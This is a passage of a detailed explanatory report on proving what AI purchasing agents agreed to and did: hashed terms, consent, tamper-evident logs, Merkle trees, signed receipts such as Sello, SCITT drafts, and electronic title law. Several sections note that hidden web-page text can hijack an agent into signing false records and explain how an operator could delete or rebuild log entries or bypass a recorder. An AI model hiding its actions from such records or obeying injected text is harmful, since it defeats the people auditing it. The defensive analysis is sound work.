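A match between the downloaded file and the seller's current hash proves only that the file is the one the seller is offering now. If the agent read "refunds within 30 days" on Monday and downloads "no refunds" on Wednesday, Wednesday's file will still match Wednesday's hash. To detect the change, the agent has to read the terms again or compare the new hash with Monday's.

The standard doesn't require the hash to be bound to the payment, although the American Arbitration Association says it is. The Legal Context Protocol's *On-Chain Binding Patterns* describes six ways to bind them on a blockchain. In the simplest, the seller puts the hash in a field of the payment, so an auditor can find it years later without help from either party. The guidance also allows a seller to show the hash only in its web messages and keep its own list of which payment went with which terms. An auditor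 would then depend on the seller's records, even in a dispute involving the seller. For ordinary payments, the earlier draft, Agent Legal Context, suggests putting the hash in an invoice's reference field, which would suit the retailer's $50,000 payment.

### From "refunds within 30 days" to "no refunds"

Suppose the supplier's terms allow refunds within 30 days, and the hash of the terms file is 4c1e (shortened from 64 characters). The retailer's agent buys the sensors on Tuesday, and the supplier sends a signed receipt containing 4c1e. On Friday the supplier changes the clause to "no refunds", and the hash becomes 9a07. A week later the retailer finds the faulty sensors and asks for its money back, and the supplier points to the new terms on its website.

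| What survives | What an arbitrator can conclude |
|---|---|
| The old file and the signed receipt | The file's hash is 4c1e, so the 30-day rule applied |
| The signed receipt and the new file | The new file's hash is 9a07, so it is not the document that applied, but what the original document said about refunds is unknown |
| Both files, but no receipt with a hash | Either version could have applied |

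In the first case, it doesn't matter who kept the old file, because the arbitrator needs to trust only the supplier's signature on the receipt, not either company's storage. The retailer can produce the file without the supplier's cooperation. The same check protects the supplier. If the agent had bought the sensors the following Monday, the receipt would contain 9a07, and the retailer could not rely on an old copy it had saved.

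In the second case, neither side kept a copy. Nobody can turn 4c1e back into text, but an arbitrator can still test candidates. Another customer may have saved the old terms, or the retailer could take the current file, put the 30-day clause back and compute the hash. If the result is 4c1e, the retailer has recovered the original, because a false match is practically impossible with a full-length hash. If the supplier also changed the date on the first page, the attempt will fail until someone guesses the old date.

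The agent has to keep the exact file it downloaded, because a copy that the retailer prints, scans or converts to another format has a different hash, even if every word is the same. This matters most for terms that a seller writes for a single customer. The Legal Context Protocol's *Private and Custom Terms* suggests sending these through a link that expires within minutes. After that, the document is gone from the seller's server and only the parties' saved copies remain. The guidance recommends that agents save the terms but doesn't require it.

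The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the file. If returns follow "our current returns policy" under the terms, the supplier can rewrite that policy without changing the file or its hash. In 2004, Grigg identified contracts that refer to other contracts as a coming problem.

### Proceeding as consent

A level 1 record shows where the terms were, but the buyer signs nothing. The Legal Context Protocol's *Examples* still treats buying after finding the terms as "affirmative consent". The protocol's *Appendix E* is more cautious and more accurate. It compares level 1 to browsewrap, terms that a website posts without asking anyone to click "I agree", and states that no binding authority settles whether an agent's purchase on this basis binds its principal.

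Grigg took the same approach to acceptance, arguing on his blog as iang (2004) that an issuer doesn't need a user's signature, just as an auditorium's owner doesn't need signatures from the audience. But an audience knows it is entering an auditorium, whereas a buyer's agent may never have opened the seller's file.

The usual American test of clear notice gives different results for people and agents. No human shopper would come across a file in a standard folder on a web server, but an agent programmed to look there would find it more easily than a link at the bottom of a page. The supplier's case therefore depends on what this particular agent did. A server log showing that the agent downloaded the terms two seconds before it paid would be better evidence than the file's existence. If the agent had never been built to use LCP, the supplier would have little evidence of notice.

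A signature at level 3 is much stronger evidence of consent, but *Appendix A* overstates this by saying that the buyer "cannot later claim it did not consent". A thief with the agent's key could have signed, or the agent could have exceeded its limits, and *Appendix E* acknowledges that a signature does not settle questions of authority. The buyer's policy would help settle them, but it is in the buyer's own records. A signed mandate that the supplier saw before the sale is better evidence, so Four Pillars suggests using LCP with AP2. Together they would prove what the agent was allowed to do (the AP2 mandate) and which terms it accepted (the LCP record).

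### Proof of a bad term

Recording a term with LCP does not make it valid. The American Arbitration Association writes that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". If the supplier sold sensors to a consumer in the European Union under a "no refunds" clause, the consumer would still have a 14-day right to cancel, even if the hash and signature were correct. The record might even help the consumer by preventing the supplier from denying that it had used the clause.

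LCP also does not address whether an agent understood the terms. An agent might accept a clause that makes the retailer pay to ship faulty sensors back to another continent, because its instructions covered only price and delivery date. The hash would prove only that the clause was in the file. In *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, a podcast episode from May 2026, the American Arbitration Association lists model mistakes and agent authority among the problems LCP does not solve.

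### Why a seller might not publish a hash

*Appendix E* notes that without a hash, a dispute about old terms favours whichever side kept better records, typically the larger company. This gives large sellers a reason to stop at level 1. If a seller publishes a hash, its customers can hold it to the old terms after it changes them.

Four Pillars adds that a seller faces no immediate penalty for ignoring LCP and would benefit from it only in the occasional dispute. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which control some of the largest protocols for purchases by agents, are not among the founding contributors and could add a similar feature of their own. Still, Four Pillars expects better-than-average adoption because a basic file costs almost nothing to publish.

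A retailer could push for more by instructing its agent to refuse any seller below level 2, as the buyer in *Appendix A* does for subscriptions. This works for a company whose orders suppliers want to keep, but a small shop whose suppliers all publish only a link would have to accept the link or stop buying.

### Terms negotiated in messages

The refund example assumed that the supplier had written its terms as a single file. Agents that bargain in ordinary language may not produce one. For example, the two agents might exchange 14 messages about the sensors and change the price three times. In the ninth message, the supplier's agent might offer to replace faulty sensors free for a year. Fisher and McCormack ask which agent should record such an agreement, and whose version counts if each keeps its own.

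LCP's method for custom terms partly solves the problem. Before payment, the supplier's system writes the final deal into one file and sends the retailer's agent the file and its hash. But the supplier chooses what goes in. If the file leaves out the one-year replacement offer, both companies will hold matching copies of an incomplete document. The retailer's agent should therefore compare the file with the messages before it accepts. The agents could also sign the whole exchange, so that a court could see the offer and decide whether the final document replaced it.

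### The ClawBank and Shodai agreement

On 18 June 2026 two start-ups, ClawBank and Shodai, announced what they called the first Ricardian contract between AI agents. ClawBank sets up companies, bank accounts and digital wallets for agents, and Shodai turns agreements into programs that track and carry out the agreed steps. According to the companies' account in Unchained, a crypto news outlet, the agents negotiated the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance conditions for a logo to be delivered in a single stage. They signed through a standard e-signature service and linked the signed document to a Shodai smart contract.

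*ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, an article about the announcement, adds that the signed text contained the smart contract's address and that the program pays automatically once the buyer accepts the work. Neither account mentions whether the program contains the hash of the text. Grigg's design depends on that hash to tie every payment to the exact wording.

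The legal parties were two companies, one for each agent, and the article reports that both were incorporated in Ohio. Neither account gives the companies' names, their owners or the price. Both accounts say that the agents executed the contract, but neither describes the logo's delivery or the payment.

The deal was also a weak test of agents dealing with strangers. Both accounts describe the negotiators as ClawBank's agents, so one start-up appears to have supplied both sides. Its founder, Justice Conder, told the agents to find another legal entity and "buy or sell something", and said this was "not a scripted demo". Joe Lubin, the Ethereum co-founder who praised the deal, is an investor in Shodai, as Shodai Network (2025) disclosed when it raised $2.5 million.

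Buying a logo is difficult through such a system because the program can release the money when the buyer accepts, but it can't check whether the design meets the brief. If the buyer unfairly rejected a good logo, the seller's company would have to rely on the written terms, and neither account reports which court or arbitrator would hear the case.

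## Signed receipts and logs that show tampering

A mandate and a hash of the terms are evidence about a single sale. To find out everything its agent did, the retailer needs a log, and the operator, here the software vendor that supplies the agent, usually writes it. Suppose that in one day the agent orders 2,000 sensors for $50,000, 1,000 reels of cable for $20,000 and 500 boxes for $5,000. The total is $75,000, which is over the retailer's limit of $60,000. If the vendor deletes the cable order from its log, the retailer sees only $55,000 of spending, which is under the limit.

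The log can be wrong even if the vendor is honest. Figuera (2026) notes in *Notarized Agents* that commercial tools for monitoring agents collect their data from the agent or from other systems the operator controls. If hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent that reports its own actions, the log relies on data from the hijacked agent.

The vendor could sign every entry, which would stop anyone else from altering one unnoticed. But the vendor could still delete a signed entry, or replace it with a different one and sign that.

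### Hash chains

A hash chain makes deletions easier to spot by putting each record's hash at the start of the next record. The toy hash gave the sensor order a 9, so the cable order becomes 09 1000 20. Multiplying each digit by its position and adding the results gives 18 + 3 + 14 = 35. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 2, which is the cable order's hash and goes in front of the box order.

| Record | Order | Hash of the record before | Its own hash |
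|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 sensors at $25 | None | 9 |
| 2 | 1,000 reels of cable at $20 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 500 boxes at $10 | 2 | 25 |

If the vendor deletes the cable order, the box order still begins with 2, the cable order's hash, but the record before it is now the sensor order, whose hash is 9. Anyone who checks the chain will find the break. Deleting records from the end leaves no break. If the vendor deletes both the cable and box orders, the sensor order remains as a valid chain of one record, and nothing in it shows that more orders followed.

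The vendor can also repair a gap in the middle, because it holds the signing key. It rewrites the box order to start with a 9, which changes that record's hash to 6, and signs the new version. The chain then passes every check. A hash chain therefore protects a log only from people who can't sign for the vendor.

A checkpoint, which is a short signed statement of the chain's length and last hash, closes both gaps. If the vendor sends the retailer a checkpoint every evening, that day's checkpoint lists a length of three records and a last hash of 25. A chain with one record contradicts it, and so does a chain of two records that ends in 6. The vendor signed both the checkpoint and the chain, so it cannot easily blame the retailer for the mismatch.

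The checkpoint has to be stored outside the vendor's control. Toraman (2026) points out in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, a proposed format for agents' records, that someone who withholds both the end of a chain and the checkpoint that would expose the gap can present records that don't contradict each other. A mismatch doesn't show whether the vendor deleted records, kept two versions of its log or made a mistake. Orders placed since the last checkpoint have no protection, so a company that worries about the last few hours of a log needs checkpoints more than once a day.

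### Merkle trees

Under Toraman's format, a verifier must reject any hash chain that doesn't start from its first record. So to prove to a bank that the sensor order is in the chain, the vendor would have to hand over every order the agent has placed since the chain began.

A Merkle tree lets the vendor prove that one record is in the log without showing the others. Suppose the log has eight orders. The vendor hashes each order, then hashes those results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root. If anyone changes an order, the root changes.

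To prove that order 8 is in the tree, the vendor supplies the order and three hashes: the hash of order 7, the joint hash of orders 5 and 6, and the joint hash of orders 1 to 4. The bank hashes order 8 and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final hash matches the root the vendor signed, order 8 was in the tree. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they reveal nothing readable about the other seven orders.

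Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The prototype built for *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (Srivastava, 2026) had proofs of 320 bytes (10 hashes) for 1,000 events and 512 bytes (16 hashes) for 50,000.

A Merkle tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose the bank saved the root when the log had four orders. When there are eight, the vendor sends the bank the joint hash of orders 5 to 8. The bank combines this with the old root, and if the result matches the new root, the first four orders are unchanged and in the same places. This is called a consistency proof. It serves the same purpose as a checkpoint, but the bank doesn't need to see any orders.

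### Logs that somebody else keeps

In the schemes described so far, the vendor both writes the records and keeps the tree. With a transparency log, another organisation keeps the tree, adds new entries at the end, signs each new root and lets outsiders inspect the result. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which publishes the certificates that authorities issue for websites so that a site's owner can spot one it never requested.

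The log's operator could still cheat by keeping two trees, showing the retailer one that contains the cable order and the bank one that doesn't. Each would get valid proofs and have no reason to suspect that another tree exists. Specialists call this equivocation.

Independent witnesses make it much harder for a log's operator to show different parties conflicting versions of the log. Each witness keeps the last root it approved and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that the log has grown without changes to earlier records. It can check this without reading the records. Suppose there are five witnesses, and the retailer and the bank both accept a root only if at least three have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to cheat by signing both. If the retailer and the bank required four signatures, at least three witnesses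 would have to cheat.

Srivastava uses a public blockchain for a similar purpose. Companies build a Merkle tree from each 60 seconds of events and publish its root there. Nobody can then backdate a record, because its root would have to appear in an earlier block. In the dispute over whether the retailer's agent accepted before its mandate ran out at 9:00, a root published at 8:58 that covered the acceptance would prove the supplier right. A root published at 9:05 would not settle the dispute, since the agent might have accepted at 8:57 and the record might have been added late.

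Srivastava's claim that this puts events in order without relying on the participants' clocks is true of events in different batches. Within a batch, the design sorts each transaction's events by the senders' timestamps, so a wrong clock can still reverse two steps of the same transaction.

Srivastava gives the example of a disputed $500,000 payment by an agent, where the buyer and the supplier each have only their own logs. A shared timeline would stop either company from changing its records later, but either could still enter false or incomplete ones.

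### Who should sign

Who signs a record matters as much as how it is stored. Figuera compares several projects that issue receipts for agents' actions but keep the signing key in different places.

| Who signs | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Agent Passport System | A hijacked agent can sign a false record |
| The agent's platform | Agent Receipts | The platform's operator can sign a false record |
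| A gateway that the operator runs | Pipelock, Attested Intelligence | The agent can't change the record, but the operator can |
| The service that received the request | Sello | The service can lie, and actions elsewhere leave no receipt |
| Both sides | Signet | Either side can refuse to sign, or both can agree on a lie |

A gateway is a program that every request between the agent and the outside world must pass through. It protects the retailer from a hijacked agent if the retailer runs it, but if the vendor runs it, the retailer still has to trust the vendor.

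*InterSAGE* (2026), a design for connecting agents across platforms, keeps the signing key in the platform's kernel, the core software beneath the agent. The agent can request a signature but never sees the key. The paper concludes that a valid signature shows the agent performed the recorded action, unless someone compromised the kernel. This exception is large when the company under suspicion runs the platform, because that company controls the kernel.

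Figuera argues that the receiving service should sign the receipt, since it observes the request directly and is independent of the agent's operator. This works well when the retailer suspects its vendor, but less well when the retailer and the supplier are in dispute. If the retailer denies ordering any sensors, a receipt signed by the supplier is only the supplier's account.

When two companies make a commitment, the most useful signature on each record is from the company that might later deny it. The supplier needs the retailer's signature on the order, and the retailer needs the supplier's signature on the receipt for its $50,000. AP2 works roughly this way, since the agent signs the purchase and the supplier signs the checkout and its receipt. One side has to sign first, though, so the supplier could take the signed order and never return a receipt.

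Signers with separate keys are not necessarily independent. Toraman distinguishes one key under two names, two keys under one administrator, two roles in the same organisation, and two separate organisations. Only separate organisations count as independent, and the verifier should confirm the separation itself. For example, if the supplier owns the warehouse that confirms its deliveries, the warehouse's signature adds little to the supplier's own.

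### Sello

Sello is Figuera's protocol for receipts that the receiving service signs. Figuera compares it to Apple's Find My network, in which strangers' iPhones report the position of a lost tag in a message that only the tag's owner can read. In this comparison, the agent is the tag, and the shops and data providers it contacts are the iPhones.

The agent carries an authorisation token, a signed pass that it shows to each service. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the owner can read. A hijacked agent can't substitute another key to hide its receipts from the owner, because that would invalidate the token's signature. The token may also list the logs to use.

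In the example, the retailer owns the agent and the vendor operates it. If the cable supplier used Sello, the order would go as follows.

1. The cable supplier checks the token's signature, then accepts or refuses the order.
2. It writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the reply, the time and the result (success, error or denied). It can add fields of its own.
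3. It encrypts the receipt with the retailer's key, signs the encrypted version with its own key and sends it to a public log.
4. The log adds the receipt to its tree and returns an inclusion proof.
5. Later, the retailer computes the hash of the token and asks each log for all the receipts filed under it.
6. For each receipt, the retailer checks the log's address and the inclusion proof, looks up the supplier's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

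The vendor can delete the cable order from its own log, but it can't delete the supplier's receipt or forge another. The retailer will learn that its agent did business with the cable supplier, but may not learn how much cable the agent bought, because the receipt's standard fields contain only a hash of the order. A retailer that distrusts its vendor may have no copy of the order to compare with that hash, so the supplier would need to put the quantity and price in the optional fields.

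Sello also has a sensible rule for stolen keys. If the cable supplier reports its key stolen at 10:00, the retailer rejects any receipt that reached the log at or after 10:00, even if the receipt gives an earlier time. A thief can write any time in a receipt but can't change when the log received it. However, Figuera suggests that services reply to the agent at once and send receipts to the log in the background, so the rule would also reject an honest receipt that was still waiting to be logged at 10:00.

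Figuera tested Sello's cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop. A complete receipt takes up 467 bytes. Creating one took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28 milliseconds. Verifying 100,000 in a batch would take about 32 seconds. These figures suggest that computing power will not limit Sello. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so the timings don't include the delay in sending a receipt to a real public log.

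Figuera is frank about what Sello can't do:

- If the agent buys from a supplier that doesn't issue receipts, the retailer finds nothing in the log.
- A supplier that colludes with the vendor can sign a false receipt. It can also sign an old event again as if it were new.
- A log that holds 20 matching receipts can return ten, and all ten will pass every check.
- Although the contents are secret, anyone can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token.
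- If the retailer loses its secret key, it can never read its old receipts.

The biggest obstacle is that no service uses Sello. Figuera writes that services have no inherent reason to issue receipts and suggests three changes that could give them one: regulators could require receipts, payment systems could require them before settling, or customers could pay more to suppliers that provide them. Making payment depend on a receipt looks the most promising for purchases, because it rewards the company that has to do the work. Electronic bills of lading spread slowly partly because nobody had arranged such an incentive.

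### The IETF's standards

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a general design for transparency logs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. SCITT is mainly for software makers, who might publish signed statements about a program's components or security flaws, but it can also handle other signed statements.

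A company signs a statement and sends it to a log. The log checks the signature against a list of trusted issuers, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to its records and returns a signed proof. If a statement is sensitive, the company can submit only its hash. The log must publish its admission rules as entries in its own records, so an auditor can repeat the checks the log made at the time.

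SCITT uses "receipt" more narrowly than commerce does, to mean a log's proof that it registered a statement. A payment receipt would be one of those statements. Steele, Birkholz and colleagues standardised the format of these proofs in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, published as RFC 9942 on 30 June 2026. COSE is a compact way to package signed data. A supplier that has the log's public key can check a proof without contacting the log. Birkholz and colleagues print a sample proof, for the last entry in a log of eight, that contains three hashes.

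Registering a statement does not make it true. Birkholz and colleagues write that registration "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", and that issuers may register some statements and withhold others. They say people should not accept a statement unless they can find proof of registration from a log they trust.

RFC 9943 covers statements with one signer, which fits a software maker better than two companies making a deal. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, engineers from Microsoft and Arm proposed an extension that would let several parties sign the same statement. The log would have to check every signature before accepting the statement. An order signed by both the retailer and the supplier could then be a single entry in the log.

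### Drafts for AI agents

Neither standard defines what a record of an agent's purchase should contain. Several people have proposed formats in Internet-Drafts, which are not standards. Anyone can submit one, it expires after at most six months, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as work in progress. Slides the IETF (2026) published for the July meeting label the agent drafts "not WG documents, not RFCs", meaning no working group had adopted them.

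*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that the agent's operator sign the records and an independent "evidence custodian" keep the log. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. The operator must create exactly one record for each "material action", such as moving money, making or changing a contract, opening regulated data, making a decision that affects a person's rights, or making a hard-to-undo change to an outside system.

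Each of Emirdag's records has a sequence number, the hash of the previous record, and hashes of what the agent received and produced, the tools it used and, optionally, its reasoning. The custodian checks the sequence as records arrive, so it would notice if record 47 followed record 45. The vendor could still avoid creating a record of the cable order and give the next number to the boxes. The sequence would then have no gap, so the custodian couldn't tell that the cable order was missing. Emirdag's draft was set to expire on 15 October 2026.

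It is unclear whether the IETF will standardise any of these formats. In July the chairs of the SCITT group offered members three options: finish the existing work and wind down, take on new work, or keep a list of formats that other groups could use. Developers did, however, use the underlying standards to register one signed statement in two independent logs and verify both proofs.

### What a receipt proves

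Toraman's draft is the most careful about the limits of such records. A receipt proves that a record was signed with a particular key and has not been altered since. Toraman rejects broader readings, arguing that an overstated record is worse than none. For example, if the vendor signs a receipt stating that the purchasing manager approved the sensor order and that the agent executed it, the signature does not prove that either happened.

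| Claim | Does the vendor's receipt prove it? | What would help to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's key issued this record, unaltered | Yes | |
| The purchasing manager approved the order | No, it contains only a name | An approval signed earlier with the manager's own key |
| The information behind the order was true | No | Evidence from outside the agent's own records |
| The supplier accepted the order | No, "executed" may mean only that the agent sent it | The supplier's signed reply |
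| 2,000 working sensors arrived | No | A signed report from an independent inspector |

The manager's approval is the easiest claim to misread. A receipt passes the same checks whether it names the real approver or someone who has never held a key. AP2's signed mandates are better evidence because the approval has its own signature. But, as Toraman notes about approvals in general, a signature cannot show who was holding the device or whether they read the screen.

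Toraman also warns against the opposite error of treating a missing approval as proof that nobody approved the order. If the retailer cannot find a signed approval, it should conclude only that it has received no acceptable evidence of one, since the approval may be in a file that the vendor did not send.

Toraman's own software did not yet produce all the fields that a SCITT log needs, and nobody had published a reproducible demonstration of registering one of these receipts. The draft is a useful analysis of evidence, but it has not shown that the format works in practice.

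### Can anyone deny what the agent did?

Security engineers use "non-repudiation" for the property that a party cannot credibly deny an action. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, extend the idea from scientific experiments to agents. Their definition starts with a rule, D, that picks out which actions need a record, such as every purchase or every message. A system provides agent non-repudiation with respect to D if every action that D picks out has an entry that fixes

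- which agent acted,
- what went in and what came out, and
- where the action came in the order of events.

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, later denies or changes any of these, a verifier will reject the record and find the altered entry.

The definition also requires completeness. A system is complete by construction if no action covered by D can take effect before its entry exists. A program that blocks every purchase until it has written the entry meets this requirement. Telling an agent to log its purchases doesn't, because a bug could make it buy without logging. If the system crashes after writing an entry but before making the purchase, the log will contain a purchase that never happened, so even a complete log needs the supplier's reply to confirm each purchase.

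Keita and Homan built a recorder called K-Veritas to meet this definition. An outside server signs a first record that contains D. A program then adds an entry before each action takes effect, linking it to the one before:

L<sub>j</sub> = Hash(e<sub>j</sub> joined to L<sub>j−1</sub>)

Here e<sub>j</sub> is the new entry and L<sub>j</sub> is its link in the chain. When the session ends, the server signs the last link. If the agent has created other agents to help it, each entry names the agent that acted, so nobody can later shift the blame from one agent to another.

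K-Veritas does not fully meet the definition when the operator is dishonest. Keita and Homan concede that a software recorder cannot be secure against someone who controls the operating system, as the vendor does on its own servers. The vendor could also run the agent outside the recorder. In the design they describe, the server signs only the first and last links of the chain, so a vendor that bypassed the recorder could rebuild the middle before closing the session. They suggest hardware that can certify which software is running on it as the next step.

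The designs fail in different ways.

| Design | Can the vendor change an entry unnoticed? | Can a purchase escape the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that the vendor signs, with no checkpoints | Yes | Yes |
| Emirdag's outside custodian | Not after registration | Yes, if the vendor never creates a record |
| K-Veritas | Yes, if it tampers with the operating system | Yes, if it gets around the recorder |
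| Sello | No | Yes, if the supplier issues no receipts |

A recorder beside the agent can cover every purchase, but it depends on the vendor's machine. Figuera suggests comparing its log with suppliers' receipts, which don't depend on the vendor but cover only the suppliers that issue them. Where the two disagree, the retailer at least knows which purchases to check.

Another way to combine them would be for suppliers to refuse any order that arrives without proof of registration in a log the retailer has named. The vendor's agent could then buy cable only by leaving a record that the retailer can find. AP2 would let the retailer put this condition in the mandate, since a supplier whose software doesn't recognise a condition must reject the order. Suppliers would have a reason to check, because filling an order that breaks the mandate could leave them unpaid. The retailer would still need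 assurance that the log returns every entry. It could download the whole log, or require registration in several logs, so that an order could be hidden only if all the log operators cooperated. The requirement would also slow purchases and reduce the choice of suppliers.

Even a complete log would not prove what the retailer wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that a key's holder signed something, which existing methods provide reliably, from proof that a person understood and intended the particular result. The second is an open problem because the model's reasoning, which connects the person's request to the agent's action, leaves no cryptographic record, so more cryptography would not help. The alternatives are to ask a person before each important action or to prove mathematically that the action falls within the instruction. AP2's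 code does a simple version of the latter when it checks that a $50,000 order is below a $60,000 limit, but an instruction such as "buy the sensors we need for spring" has no limit that code could check.

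## Custody records and electronic documents of title

A signed order, a saved copy of the terms and a well-kept log can all help prove that the retailer bought 2,000 sensors. That fact will never change, and extra copies of the evidence make it easier to prove. Custody is harder to record, because the record has to show who is entitled to the sensors now, and therefore that nobody else is. No single file can prove that, since the recipient can't see what the sender did with the other copies.

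### One receipt, two banks

Suppose a warehouse holds the sensors, worth $50,000, and emails the supplier a signed electronic receipt. On Monday the supplier forwards the file to Bank A as security for a $40,000 loan. On Tuesday it forwards the same file to Bank B and borrows another $40,000. The supplier then goes bankrupt. The sensors will fetch $50,000 at best, so the banks lose at least $30,000 between them.

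Both banks checked the warehouse's signature, and it was valid. A transparency log that accepts every properly signed statement would have stored both pledges. Bank B might have found the first pledge by searching the log, but only if Bank A had registered it.

A register of control prevents the second pledge by keeping one current holder for each receipt and accepting transfers only from that holder.

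| When | Signed instruction | Holder at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The warehouse issues the receipt to the supplier | Nobody | The supplier becomes the holder |
| Monday, 14:00 | The supplier transfers it to Bank A | The supplier | Bank A becomes the holder |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The supplier transfers it to Bank B | Bank A | The register rejects the transfer |

The supplier's signature is still valid on Tuesday, but the supplier is no longer the holder. Bank B may still have a perfect copy of the receipt, so the bank should lend only once the register names it as the holder. The early shipping registries worked on the same principle, as do blockchain tokens.

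The register protects Bank A only if the warehouse delivers the sensors to the registered holder and nobody else. It also can't stop the warehouse from issuing two receipts for the same sensors, by mistake or to help the supplier cheat. Two banks could then each be the undisputed holder of a receipt for those sensors.

The register also omits loans that don't depend on the receipt. Bank B could lend in return for a charge, a claim on the sensors that doesn't require the lender to hold them or the receipt. Under American law, a lender that holds a negotiable warehouse receipt, which gives its holder the right to the goods, generally ranks ahead of a lender that later files a claim against those goods.

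### Functional equivalence

Bank A's entry in the register may have no effect against the supplier's other creditors unless the law recognises it. Most legislators use functional equivalence to deal with this. They identify what a paper document does, then give the same legal effect to an electronic record that does it too. For example, a writing requirement exists so that people can consult the words later, and an electronic file that remains readable allows that.

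Possession is harder to translate, because it is a physical fact about a physical thing. Castellani (2025), in *Closing the Trade Digitalisation Gap*, a set of slides on UNCITRAL's work, calls defining its equivalent "the key challenge". UNCITRAL's solution was its 2017 Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records. Under this law, an electronic record can replace a paper document such as a warehouse receipt if it contains the same required information and a reliable method

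- identifies it as the record that counts,
- allows someone to control it from its creation until it expires, and
- keeps its information complete and unaltered, apart from authorised changes.

Where the law requires possession, exclusive control satisfies the requirement, as long as the method also identifies the person in control.

UNCITRAL (2018) explains that the drafters abandoned an earlier idea, "uniqueness", partly because an absolute guarantee against copying, which paper doesn't provide either, might not be technically feasible. They replaced it with singularity and control. Singularity means that people can tell which record carries the right to the goods, and control means that they can tell who holds that record. A record can have one without the other, as when someone has exclusive control of a record that exists in several competing versions.

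The Model Law doesn't define control because control stands in for possession, whose meaning varies from country to country. It also doesn't require the person in control to be the rightful one. A thief who takes control of the receipt is in the same position as a thief who steals a paper original, and national law determines the consequences. Unlike a platform's rulebook, a statute based on the Model Law can bind creditors who never signed anything.

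### Why the Law Commission chose possession

The rights in a bill of lading belong to whoever holds it, but English law allowed people to possess only tangible things, which excluded electronic bills. In *Electronic trade documents*, the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, blamed this rule for keeping nearly all trade documents on paper. The history of electronic bills suggests that the law was only one of several causes.

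The Commission recommended allowing people to possess an electronic document that meets certain conditions. This let a short Act apply a large body of existing law to such documents. In a pledge, for instance, the borrower transfers possession of something to the lender as security. Once a lender can possess an electronic receipt, the supplier can pledge it to Bank A in the ordinary way, without Parliament having to create a new kind of pledge.

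Under the UK Parliament's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023*, a reliable system must

- distinguish the document from copies,
- protect it against unauthorised alteration,
- prevent more than one person from exercising control at a time, treating people who act jointly as one person,
- let anyone who can exercise control prove it, and
- make sure that a transfer ends the previous holder's ability to exercise control.

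Someone who controls an electronic trade document doesn't automatically possess it. According to DSIT's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023), courts will decide who has possession under the common law, which considers both factual control and intention.

The Act lists warehouse receipts as an example, but it covers a receipt only if law or commercial practice requires a person to possess it to claim performance of an obligation. DSIT notes that warehouse receipts are not documents of title at common law. If the warehouse would release the sensors to any customer who proved their identity, the receipt might fall outside the Act, and holding it would give Bank A little protection. Bank A should therefore insist on a receipt stating that the warehouse will deliver only to its holder.

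### Comparing the American tests

American states base their commercial law on a model text, the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC). Its Article 7 covers documents of title, including warehouse receipts. Article 12, added in 2022, covers other digital records that a person can control, such as cryptocurrency. Slides published by the Maine Legislature describe this control as "digital possession".

The New York State Senate's *Control of Electronic Document of Title* (2025) contains an Article 7 test for control that took effect on 3 June 2026. The older route, which is still available, requires a single "authoritative copy" that names the holder. The new route allows several authoritative copies, which suits a blockchain. Under this route, the holder must be able to tell authoritative copies from other copies and to identify itself, for example with a cryptographic key. It must also have exclusive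 power to transfer control and to stop others from changing the named holder.

| | Model Law | UK Act | UCC Article 7 | UCC Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Electronic versions of transferable paper documents | Trade documents that people need to possess | Documents of title | Other controllable records |
| Copies | The method identifies the record that counts | The system distinguishes the document from copies | The holder can identify authoritative copies | No test |
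| Control | One person has it exclusively | Only one person or group can exercise it at a time | Exclusive power to transfer and to block changes of holder | Exclusive power to transfer and to stop others from benefiting |
| After a transfer | Control passes to the new holder | The old holder must lose the ability to exercise control | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Reliability | Reliable enough for its purpose, or proven to have worked | A reliable system | The system must reliably identify the holder | No test |
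| Effect | Control satisfies a requirement of possession | A person can possess the document, as with paper | Control replaces possession | A good-faith buyer can take the record free of rival claims |

These differences could decide a dispute. Suppose the supplier gives Bank A a copy of its secret key instead of moving the receipt to the bank's key, so that either of them can transfer the receipt. Under the UK Act, the supplier hasn't transferred the document, because a transfer must leave the supplier unable to exercise control. Under the Article 12 test, set out in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), a power can be exclusive even if two people share it. A bank that can act alone may therefore have legal control and still lose the record if the supplier transfers it. Article 7 has a similar sharing rule, but New York's wording applies it expressly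 only to the power to block changes, not to the power to transfer.

Reliability is the least settled part of the UK Act. Under the Model Law, a party can defend a method by proving that it worked in the case at hand. If a register correctly named Bank A as the holder until hackers disabled it, the bank could rely on that fact. The UK Act has no equivalent clause, so a court must still find that the system was reliable. It may consider the system's security, independent audits, industry standards and anything else relevant.

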